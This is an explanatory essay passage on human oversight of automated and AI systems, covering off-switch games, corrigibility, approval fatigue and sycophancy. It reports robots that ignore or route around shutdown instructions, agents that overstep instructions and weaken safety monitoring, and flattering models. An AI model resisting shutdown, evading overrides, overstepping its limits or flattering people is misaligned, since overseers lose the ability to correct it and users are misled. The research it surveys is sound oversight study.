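The last factor can't exceed 1, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. Suppose the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 98% of failures to act, and drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents an accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. A warning prevents one with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.65.

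The computer also makes mistakes in safe situations, and these do more harm when it can brake, because needless emergency braking can cause a collision from behind, while a needless warning is irritating. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is unsafe and the computer misreads 1% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 episodes in which the driver isn't braking, automatic braking prevents about 0.28 more accidents than warnings do. It also brakes needlessly 999 × 0.01 × 0.98 times, or about 9.8, which is about 35 times for each additional accident prevented. If needless warnings do no harm, giving the computer authority to brake is better only when an accident is more than about 35 times as bad as a needless braking.

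A fatal crash easily passes that test, but a dented bumper might not. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to 3.5 if the computer misreads only 0.1% of safe situations, and rises to about 105 if drivers respond to 90% of warnings instead of 70%. Drivers may not keep responding to 70% of warnings, because with these numbers about ten of every eleven would be false. Inagaki and Sheridan mention drivers' distrust as a danger of false warnings. The computer could make fewer errors by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The delay matters less if the system brakes by itself.

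A loan officer has more time to decide than a driver does. If she ignores warnings about unverified payslips because she is rushed, the bank can give her another day, which may improve her response without transferring any authority to the software. The case for letting software block a loan is therefore weaker than the case for letting a car brake on its own, unless the bank has reason to think extra time wouldn't help.

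### Hard and soft protection

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer infers the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the other lane.

Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Hard protection prevents an accident whenever the computer detects both the manoeuvre and the danger, while soft protection also requires the driver to give up the manoeuvre. If the computer is wrong, however, hard protection stops a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes it harder. Mistakes are also more likely here than in the braking case, because a foot on the brake is easier to detect than an intention to change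 lanes.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007, 2008), drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though hard protection prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer never made an error, so the drivers' reluctance was not a response to seeing it fail. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. They suggest soft protection as a compromise because the machine can take authority and the driver can take it back.

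Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint effort of government, industry and universities, adopted a similar rule for driver assistance: the driver must be able to override the system while it is acting. Inagaki wrote in 2011 that regulators were wary even of emergency braking because they worried drivers would pay less attention if the car protected them, so manufacturers designed the system to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking this way, because it acts for only a few seconds. That leaves them no time to benefit from paying less attention or to correct the system if it fails.

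At the lending desk, software that runs a payslip check the officer forgot is like automatic braking, and she will probably be glad of it. Software that stops her from approving a loan is like lane protection. A soft version would let her continue after writing down her reasons, which would suit a disagreement about how to count a freelancer's income. It would do little about the defiant officer who favours friends, because that officer could write down any reason. Hard protection, which the officer could not override, is the better choice there, provided that a manager can lift it so that a person still has authority over the software.

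### The off-switch game

The engineers asked when a person should lose authority to a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a machine might leave people the authority to turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it after someone turns it off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. As in other assistance games, the robot aims to maximise value for a human, and only she knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0.

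If the human decides rationally, she blocks the robot's action only when it would harm her. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, even if it is 99% sure. Her refusal, unlike a power cut, is evidence that the action was a mistake.

People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, in which a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A simple calculation shows how the balance changes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human judges it correctly with probability *q* in either case. Acting alone is worth

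0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Deferring is worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4.

Deferring is therefore better than acting alone only when *q* exceeds 0.6. Deference is worth 6 with a perfect judge, but with a judge who is right half the time it is worth 1, which is less than acting alone.

With equal stakes on both sides, the threshold equals the robot's confidence that the action is good, as long as that confidence is above one half. A robot that is 95% sure gains by deferring only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad, at −100, acting alone is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 14.5*q* − 5, so the threshold falls to about 0.66. An agent therefore has good reason to ask before it deletes a database, even if it is nearly certain that nobody needs the data.

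In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how small the advantage of deferring can be. An assistant thinks that a hotel's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. The expected value is 40 if the assistant books at once and 40.5 if it asks first. But the user's answer might misrepresent what she wants, because it is misheard or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, booking without asking is better by the assistant's own calculation.

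Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, analysed cases where the machine knows things that the human doesn't. They found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Surprisingly, giving the two a limited way to communicate can make the machine defer less. The lending agent likewise has read documents on every file that the officer hasn't seen.

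### If the machine's estimate is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the machine's estimates of the action's value and of *q* are sound. A machine that underestimates human judgement will overrule people who are right, and its own calculation won't reveal the mistake. Neth points out that this defeats much of the purpose of the game. Designers hoped uncertainty would make a machine defer even if they had specified its goals incorrectly, but whether it defers depends on its starting beliefs, which may be just as hard to specify.

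*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that always obey with robots that infer what the human wants and act on that. If the human is imperfect and the robot's model is correct, the inferring robot does better, though it must sometimes disobey to do so. But in simulations, a robot whose model omitted something the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations was more obedient, and this error did much less harm. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot always obeys and tests whether its model can account for the orders it receives.

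Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, goes further and removes the robot's choice about whether to shut down. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes a disastrous action look good. When it has the error, it ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that shutting down is worse. Half of the faulty cases end in a loss of 50, which is enough to make the human lose on average, whatever she does. If the robot's designers hard-code it to obey the shutdown instruction, she has a strategy that gains 0.9 on average.

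Here the human keeps authority whatever the machine calculates, because the calculation may be wrong. Designers need to make only one small component reliable, instead of the machine's entire model of human values. But an override works only if the machine can't avoid it. In a later version of the example, the faulty robot can take a route on which the shutdown instruction never reaches it, and the human loses again.

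*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes building the priority into the machine's goals. It ranks values connected with accepting correction strictly above success at the task, so no amount of task value can outweigh them. This removes the comparison with *q*, but Carey's problem would return if developers implemented the ranking incorrectly.

None of this shows that people judge well, and Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that they often don't. He thinks some decision-makers should commit in advance to following an AI system, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow advice least when it would help most. In the game, this would mean that *q* is lowest when the human is most inclined to overrule the AI.

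If he is right about a particular task, letting a person overrule the model case by case will make the results worse. But Odysseus chose to be tied up, and a bank that commits to its model on small loans can still review that commitment next quarter. Carey argues for keeping the ability to stop a faulty machine, which is compatible with rarely using it. A bank can reasonably take individual loan decisions away from the officer while ensuring that somebody can still shut the system down.

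### Whether control is a fixed sum

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the ten-level scale's implication that a machine can gain control only if a person loses it. He plots human control and automation on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

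Shneiderman doesn't think every device should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that the manual did not describe and that pilots were not trained to switch off. He approves of some hard protections that limit pilots' control, such as interlocks that stop them from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

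In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues also criticize supervisory control, adaptive automation and several other approaches for using levels of autonomy to decide which tasks go to the machine. They argue that designers should start from interdependence, or what each party needs from the other. Shneiderman criticizes the scale too but rejects Johnson's view of machines as teammates, so the two criticisms don't depend on whether machines should be seen that way.

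The criticism is right if control means influence over results. Suppose the loan software let the officer see which documents were missing, test how a different loan term would affect repayment, and send the agent back for more evidence. The desk would be more automated and she would have more control. But if she wants to approve a loan and the software is set to refuse it, only one of those decisions can take effect. Giving either the officer or the software final authority over a decision takes it from the other, so adding a second axis doesn't remove the choice between levels 5 and 6.

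### Permissions for current agents

The coding and personal agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly divide authority by type of action. A coding agent may read files freely but ask before it changes them or runs a command that reaches the internet. Users can often approve an action once, approve all similar actions for the rest of a session, or let the agent work without asking inside a restricted environment. Personal agents, which work through someone's email, calendar or payment accounts, may draft a message freely but ask for confirmation before they send it or buy something.

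*The Oversight Game* (2025) models this arrangement. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees the agent. The agent learns when to ask from the rewards it receives, and need not be uncertain about what the human wants. This is closer to how developers can train an agent, but badly chosen rewards could teach it to ask too rarely.

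The braking model helps explain why having the agent ask about everything isn't the safest setting. If nearly every request is harmless, the user has to interrupt her work hundreds of times to catch one bad command, and she may begin to approve requests without reading them. If she does, the requests lower the *q* they were meant to use. It makes more sense for the agent to ask about actions that are hard to undo and proceed with those the user can easily reverse.

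A blanket approval resembles Odysseus's ropes, except that the user may not know what she has agreed to. Someone who lets an agent run "test commands" for a session has approved commands the agent hasn't written yet. A restricted environment is hard protection applied to the machine. Like Carey's override, it works only if the agent can't find a way around it.

In a company, people other than the user also have a claim to authority. The bank might let the officer approve routine document requests but not raise the agent's lending limit. A permission prompt lets her accept or refuse only the agent's next action, so the bank might also let her stop the agent on every file when she finds a general fault, such as the missing payslip check.

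## How human supervision fails

The officer can stop the lending agent for a general fault only if she notices it. Even if she is honest, competent and wants the bank's loans to be sound and lawful, she may miss it because her attention has drifted, because she has lost track of what the agent is doing, or because she has assessed so few files herself that she no longer recognizes a bad one. Psychologists and engineers were studying these failures decades before AI agents existed.

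### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, much of which is taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than running the plant on an ordinary day, and the operator gets less practice for it because the machine now handles the ordinary days.

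A practised operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments. Someone who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and correct repeatedly, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but operators responding to an alarm in an automated plant don't have that time.

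Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is unclear how a person could tell which of those decisions are wrong, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task".

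The loan officer has the advantage that she rarely has to take over quickly, because she can usually put a file aside and read it for an hour. But her skills are just as much at risk. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An officer who joins the bank after it starts using the agent may never have assessed an application from scratch.

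### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call it "complacency" when people check a machine too little because it has worked well so far. In the best-known experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), 24 people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation. An automated system monitored the engines, and participants had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the missed malfunctions when reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant.

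People watched the engines very well when that was their only task. So the participants seem to have moved their attention to work that appeared to need it more, which is usually sensible. The officer does the same when she skims the agent's tidy files so that she can spend time on a difficult one.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that was right about 94% of the time. All of them had gauges, which the researchers told them were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it 65% of the time.

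The missing payslip check resembles the first of these errors, because the officer doesn't look when nothing on the screen prompts her to. She risks the second error if the agent recommends approval even though the payslip doesn't match the bank statement. A warning for each known problem would help with files like that, but it could make the first error more likely, because she may start to assume that a file without a warning is fine.

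### Losing track and losing skill

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task in which a computer's role ranged over five levels, from none to making every decision. When the computer failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had seen the relevant facts but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris suggest that people process information less actively when they only have to watch.

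An officer can lose track of a file in the same way. She may remember from the agent's summary that the applicant is self-employed and has two accounts, but may not have worked out that the income in one account is a transfer from the other.

Skill takes longer to decline, so it is harder to study in a laboratory. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

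A related problem is that people who work with AI may never acquire the skills they need to supervise it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. A quiz on the same day can't show what people will know in a year, but the result matters for supervision because these programmers would later have to review an agent's work.

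### Better routine work, worse recovery

Onnasch and co-authors (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, or if it extended to a later one. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score and −1 if every increase went with a lower one.

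| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help until the automation failed. Failures were most likely to cause harm when a system had moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The bank's lending software makes that move when it displays "Refuse" instead of a credit score.

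The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over, and some of those found no decline. The correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size. Other human-factors researchers doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in a complex plant, whose behaviour is hard to foresee.

Even a real trade-off may be worth making. Suppose the agent prevents 10 errors per 1,000 files when it works, but leads to 200 extra errors per 1,000 when it is faulty, because the officer is out of practice. The bank still makes fewer errors overall as long as the agent is faulty on less than about 4.8% of files. But the bank may not know that percentage, and the officer, who is best placed to notice it rising, is out of practice.

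### How many agents one person can supervise

Attention also sets a limit on numbers. Robotics researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate how many machines one person can handle from two quantities: how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and how long the person then spends on it. The estimate is

number of agents = (time alone ÷ time per check) + 1.

If an agent works for 20 minutes on a loan file and the officer needs 4 minutes to review it, she can review five other agents' files while the first agent works. She can therefore supervise 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents.

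Six is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents finish one at a time, at even intervals. If all six finish together, the last file waits 20 minutes for review. If working and review times instead vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, as in the usual queueing model), each file waits about 5.7 minutes on average for the officer, even though she has nothing to review 19% of the time.

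Switching between files makes this worse. If she needs two minutes to remember where each applicant's case stood, a check takes six minutes. The formula then gives 20 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 4.3, so she can handle four agents. If the bank gives her six anyway, the average wait rises to almost 13 minutes and she is busy 93% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such delays to a simulation of one operator controlling several drones. The number of drones the operator could manage fell by up to 67%, mostly because the operator lost track of the situation and was slow to notice that a drone needed help.

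The two quantities also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but that the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By the formula, longer stretches let one person supervise more agents. But longer stretches also usually take longer to review, and if review time grows in proportion, the person can supervise more agents only by checking a smaller share of the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 69% of 203 surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

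### What people approve

A coding agent that asks permission before each command relies on someone reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reader would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they look harder at plans than at commands.

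In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, showed them a permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the automated check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

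These testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may do better on projects they care about. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention. But people mostly interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, or because the agent was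 slow, so the figures don't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous command.

Developers who review code carefully or know about the risks of agents don't necessarily check agents' actions closely before approving them. Among the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent the profession.

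Even a careful reader cannot judge some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The paper gives the example of a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script, which could contain any code.

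Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Tired users approve without reading, and people who hand over the work lose the knowledge they would need to check it. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, which would favour agents whose plans are easy to approve without scrutiny. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn, based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference that software should learn.

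The evidence is strongest for the loss of attention. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from other kinds of automation and AI use, and on people's own accounts. They offer the training loop as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

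### Giving the work back

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in the same kind of flight simulation as the complacency experiment. Participants watched an automated engine monitor over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone caught few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then returned it to the automation. Afterwards they caught significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated. Giving the task back only to those who had been monitoring badly worked about as well.

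The bank could copy this by having the officer assess a few files each day without the agent. Based on the experiment, she would probably watch the agent more closely for a while afterwards. But the experiment lasted an afternoon, so it is no evidence that ten minutes a day would preserve a skill for years. The bank would also lose some of the agent's speed and accuracy on those files, so a busy manager is likely to cancel this practice first.

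### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to make people think before the machine's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions, people had to make their own choice first, ask for the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear. People followed wrong suggestions less often in these versions than when the AI simply added explanations. But they liked these versions less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped the most.

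For the officer, this would mean recording "approve" or "refuse" before the agent's recommendation appears. That would guard against a bad recommendation but not against a poor selection of documents, since the agent would still choose what she reads. She would also have to do most of the work that the recommendation was supposed to save. A developer can't write the whole program first to check the agent's version, but could note beforehand which files ought to change. That would at least expose an agent that did more than it was told, which 51% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave as a reason for stepping in.

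Asking people to set rules in advance protected them less than asking them about every action in one study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

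### Planting errors

The third remedy is to let people experience the machine's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting one. The experiment was small, and people who check more can still miss errors, but it supports including a few of the agent's real mistakes in an officer's training.

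Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in live work and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if the planted errors are rare and the bank tells officers about the practice. But when planted errors are rare, it takes a long time to measure how many an officer catches. If she handles 30 files a day and the bank plants a forged payslip in one of every 100, she will see 20 forgeries in about 67 working days. If she catches 14, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The test also covers only the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

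### Replacing oversight with limits

A more radical response is to stop relying on the supervisor. Bainbridge accepted this for failures that unfold within seconds. She argued that a plant where such failures can happen needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the risk to people increases as they give up more control. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that agents work quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before a human supervisor has understood it.

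A limit on what the machine can do doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the lending agent has no access to the payment system, it can't pay out a loan by mistake, even when its supervisor is tired. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

People also have to supervise the limits they set on an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that commercial remedies for approval fatigue either widen what the agent may do without asking or depend on someone having configured a restricted environment correctly. Still, an engineer can check a configuration once, with a colleague and without hurry, which is far easier than reading hundreds of approval requests a day.

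The larger difficulty is that a limit covers only what someone can specify beforehand. The bank can bar the agent from approving loans above $20,000, but it can't write a rule against misjudging a freelancer's prospects. Automated checks that use judgement can cover some of what fixed limits miss, but Anthropic's version missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

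This suggests using limits for actions that the bank never wants or could not undo, and saving the officer's attention for cases that need judgement. Some decisions will fit neither category. If officers keep missing planted forgeries and the bank cannot automatically confirm payslips with employers, reviewing the agent's files more often won't help, and the bank should not let the agent handle loans that depend on a payslip.

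## How the human side can misdirect the team

An officer who always paid attention could still misdirect the team. She might give an instruction that permits more than she meant, or reward the agent for agreeing with her. The agent might change her views about who deserves a loan. She might want something the bank doesn't want, or face a kind of decision that her sense of right and wrong never prepared her for. Asking her to watch the agent more closely does little to prevent these errors, because she is judging it by the same mistaken aim.

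### Instructions that leave permission open

Suppose the officer tells the agent to "clear the backlog by Friday". Employers take two days to confirm a payslip, and the instruction doesn't mention confirmation, so the agent could assume it may skip that step. She wouldn't have allowed that, but it didn't occur to her to say so. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of more than 400 papers, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) list this as the weakness of building AI that does what it is told, since nobody can state a broad objective precisely enough to cover everything they care about.

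The evidence is mostly reports from practice. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions too broadly, as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also reported stepping in when an agent exceeded its instructions. Neither source includes a measure of how often agents overstep ordinary instructions like this.

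The agent can check its reading of the officer's wishes by asking her. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says an AI should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to the person, how sure it is of its own guess and how annoying the question would be. If wrongly skipping a confirmation costs the bank $2,000 on average and interrupting the officer costs $5, the agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 0.25% chance that she would object. But an agent that has misread her may be too sure of its guess to ask. Christiano accepts that even a well-meaning AI can make this mistake.

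The bank could add a rule that an instruction about speed never waives a control, and that anyone who wants to waive one has to name it. The rule would apply however confident the agent was. It would have kept the payslip check in place, though it can't protect a safeguard that nobody thought to list.

### Approval that rewards agreement

Suppose the bank trains the agent on the officer's ratings of its write-ups, and she is mistaken about 20% of files. She approves 95% of correct write-ups that match her view, 85% of wrong ones that match it, and 60% of correct ones that contradict it. She would then approve 88% of write-ups from an agent that is always right (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%) and 93% from one that always agrees with her (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85%), although the second agent would be wrong on 20% of files. Training on her ratings would therefore favour the agent that agrees with her, as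 would a manager who bought whichever product officers liked best.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this behaviour, in which a model flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

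In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who had a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had a non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to act to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. The experiment measured intentions, not what people did afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues had no independent account of who was right in those conflicts. Still, people preferred the version that made them less likely to reconsider, and that preference would mislead the bank. In technical work, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also cites a finding that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions.

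It is less clear that approval teaches models to flatter. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model towards the preferred kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model already gives. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which this training did amplify sycophancy. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

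Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models already had at least 92% of their post-preference-training score before that stage began. They had picked up most of their sycophancy from general text and from example conversations that developers had chosen.

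These models were small, and their training data may not have met the theorem's condition, so the results don't contradict each other. The bank could stop training on officers' ratings and still have an agent that flatters the officers, because the agent may have had that tendency before the bank began training it.

The bank can test for this by submitting the same file twice, once with a note that the officer expects to approve it and once with a note that she expects to refuse it. If the recommendation changes to match the note, the agent is deferring to her. Researchers have run a similar test with moral conflicts, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a finding that models sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases.

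The test works only where the officer's opinion ought to make no difference. If she knows the applicant's employer is about to close, for example, the agent should change its recommendation. Comparing recommendations with repayments would be a better test, but repayments take years, and applicants the bank refused never make any.

### When the agent changes the person

So far the agent has adapted to the officer's fixed views, but the agent can also change what the officer thinks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for the risk that the person would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make value-laden choices for them, such as what to write to a partner.

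Of the severe dangers, potential for false belief was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development. The AI seldom invented the falsehood and more often confirmed one that the person had proposed, which the person then built on. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

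Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because they could see only one conversation at a time. They found signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound. Conversations about credit files are unlike those about romantic relationships, so the rate at a lending desk is probably nearer to the software figure.

They also give a reason to worry about teams in particular. People will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the fastest teams are those whose human members have stopped applying their own values, those teams may win. At the bank, an officer who accepts the agent's idea of a deserving applicant will get through more files than one who argues with it, and may get promoted instead.

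Persuasion experiments give a better idea of how much an AI can change the opinions of someone who didn't ask to be persuaded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds in written conversations about British policy. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

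The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. The persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

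Hidden influence had far less effect than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36. On one policy question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

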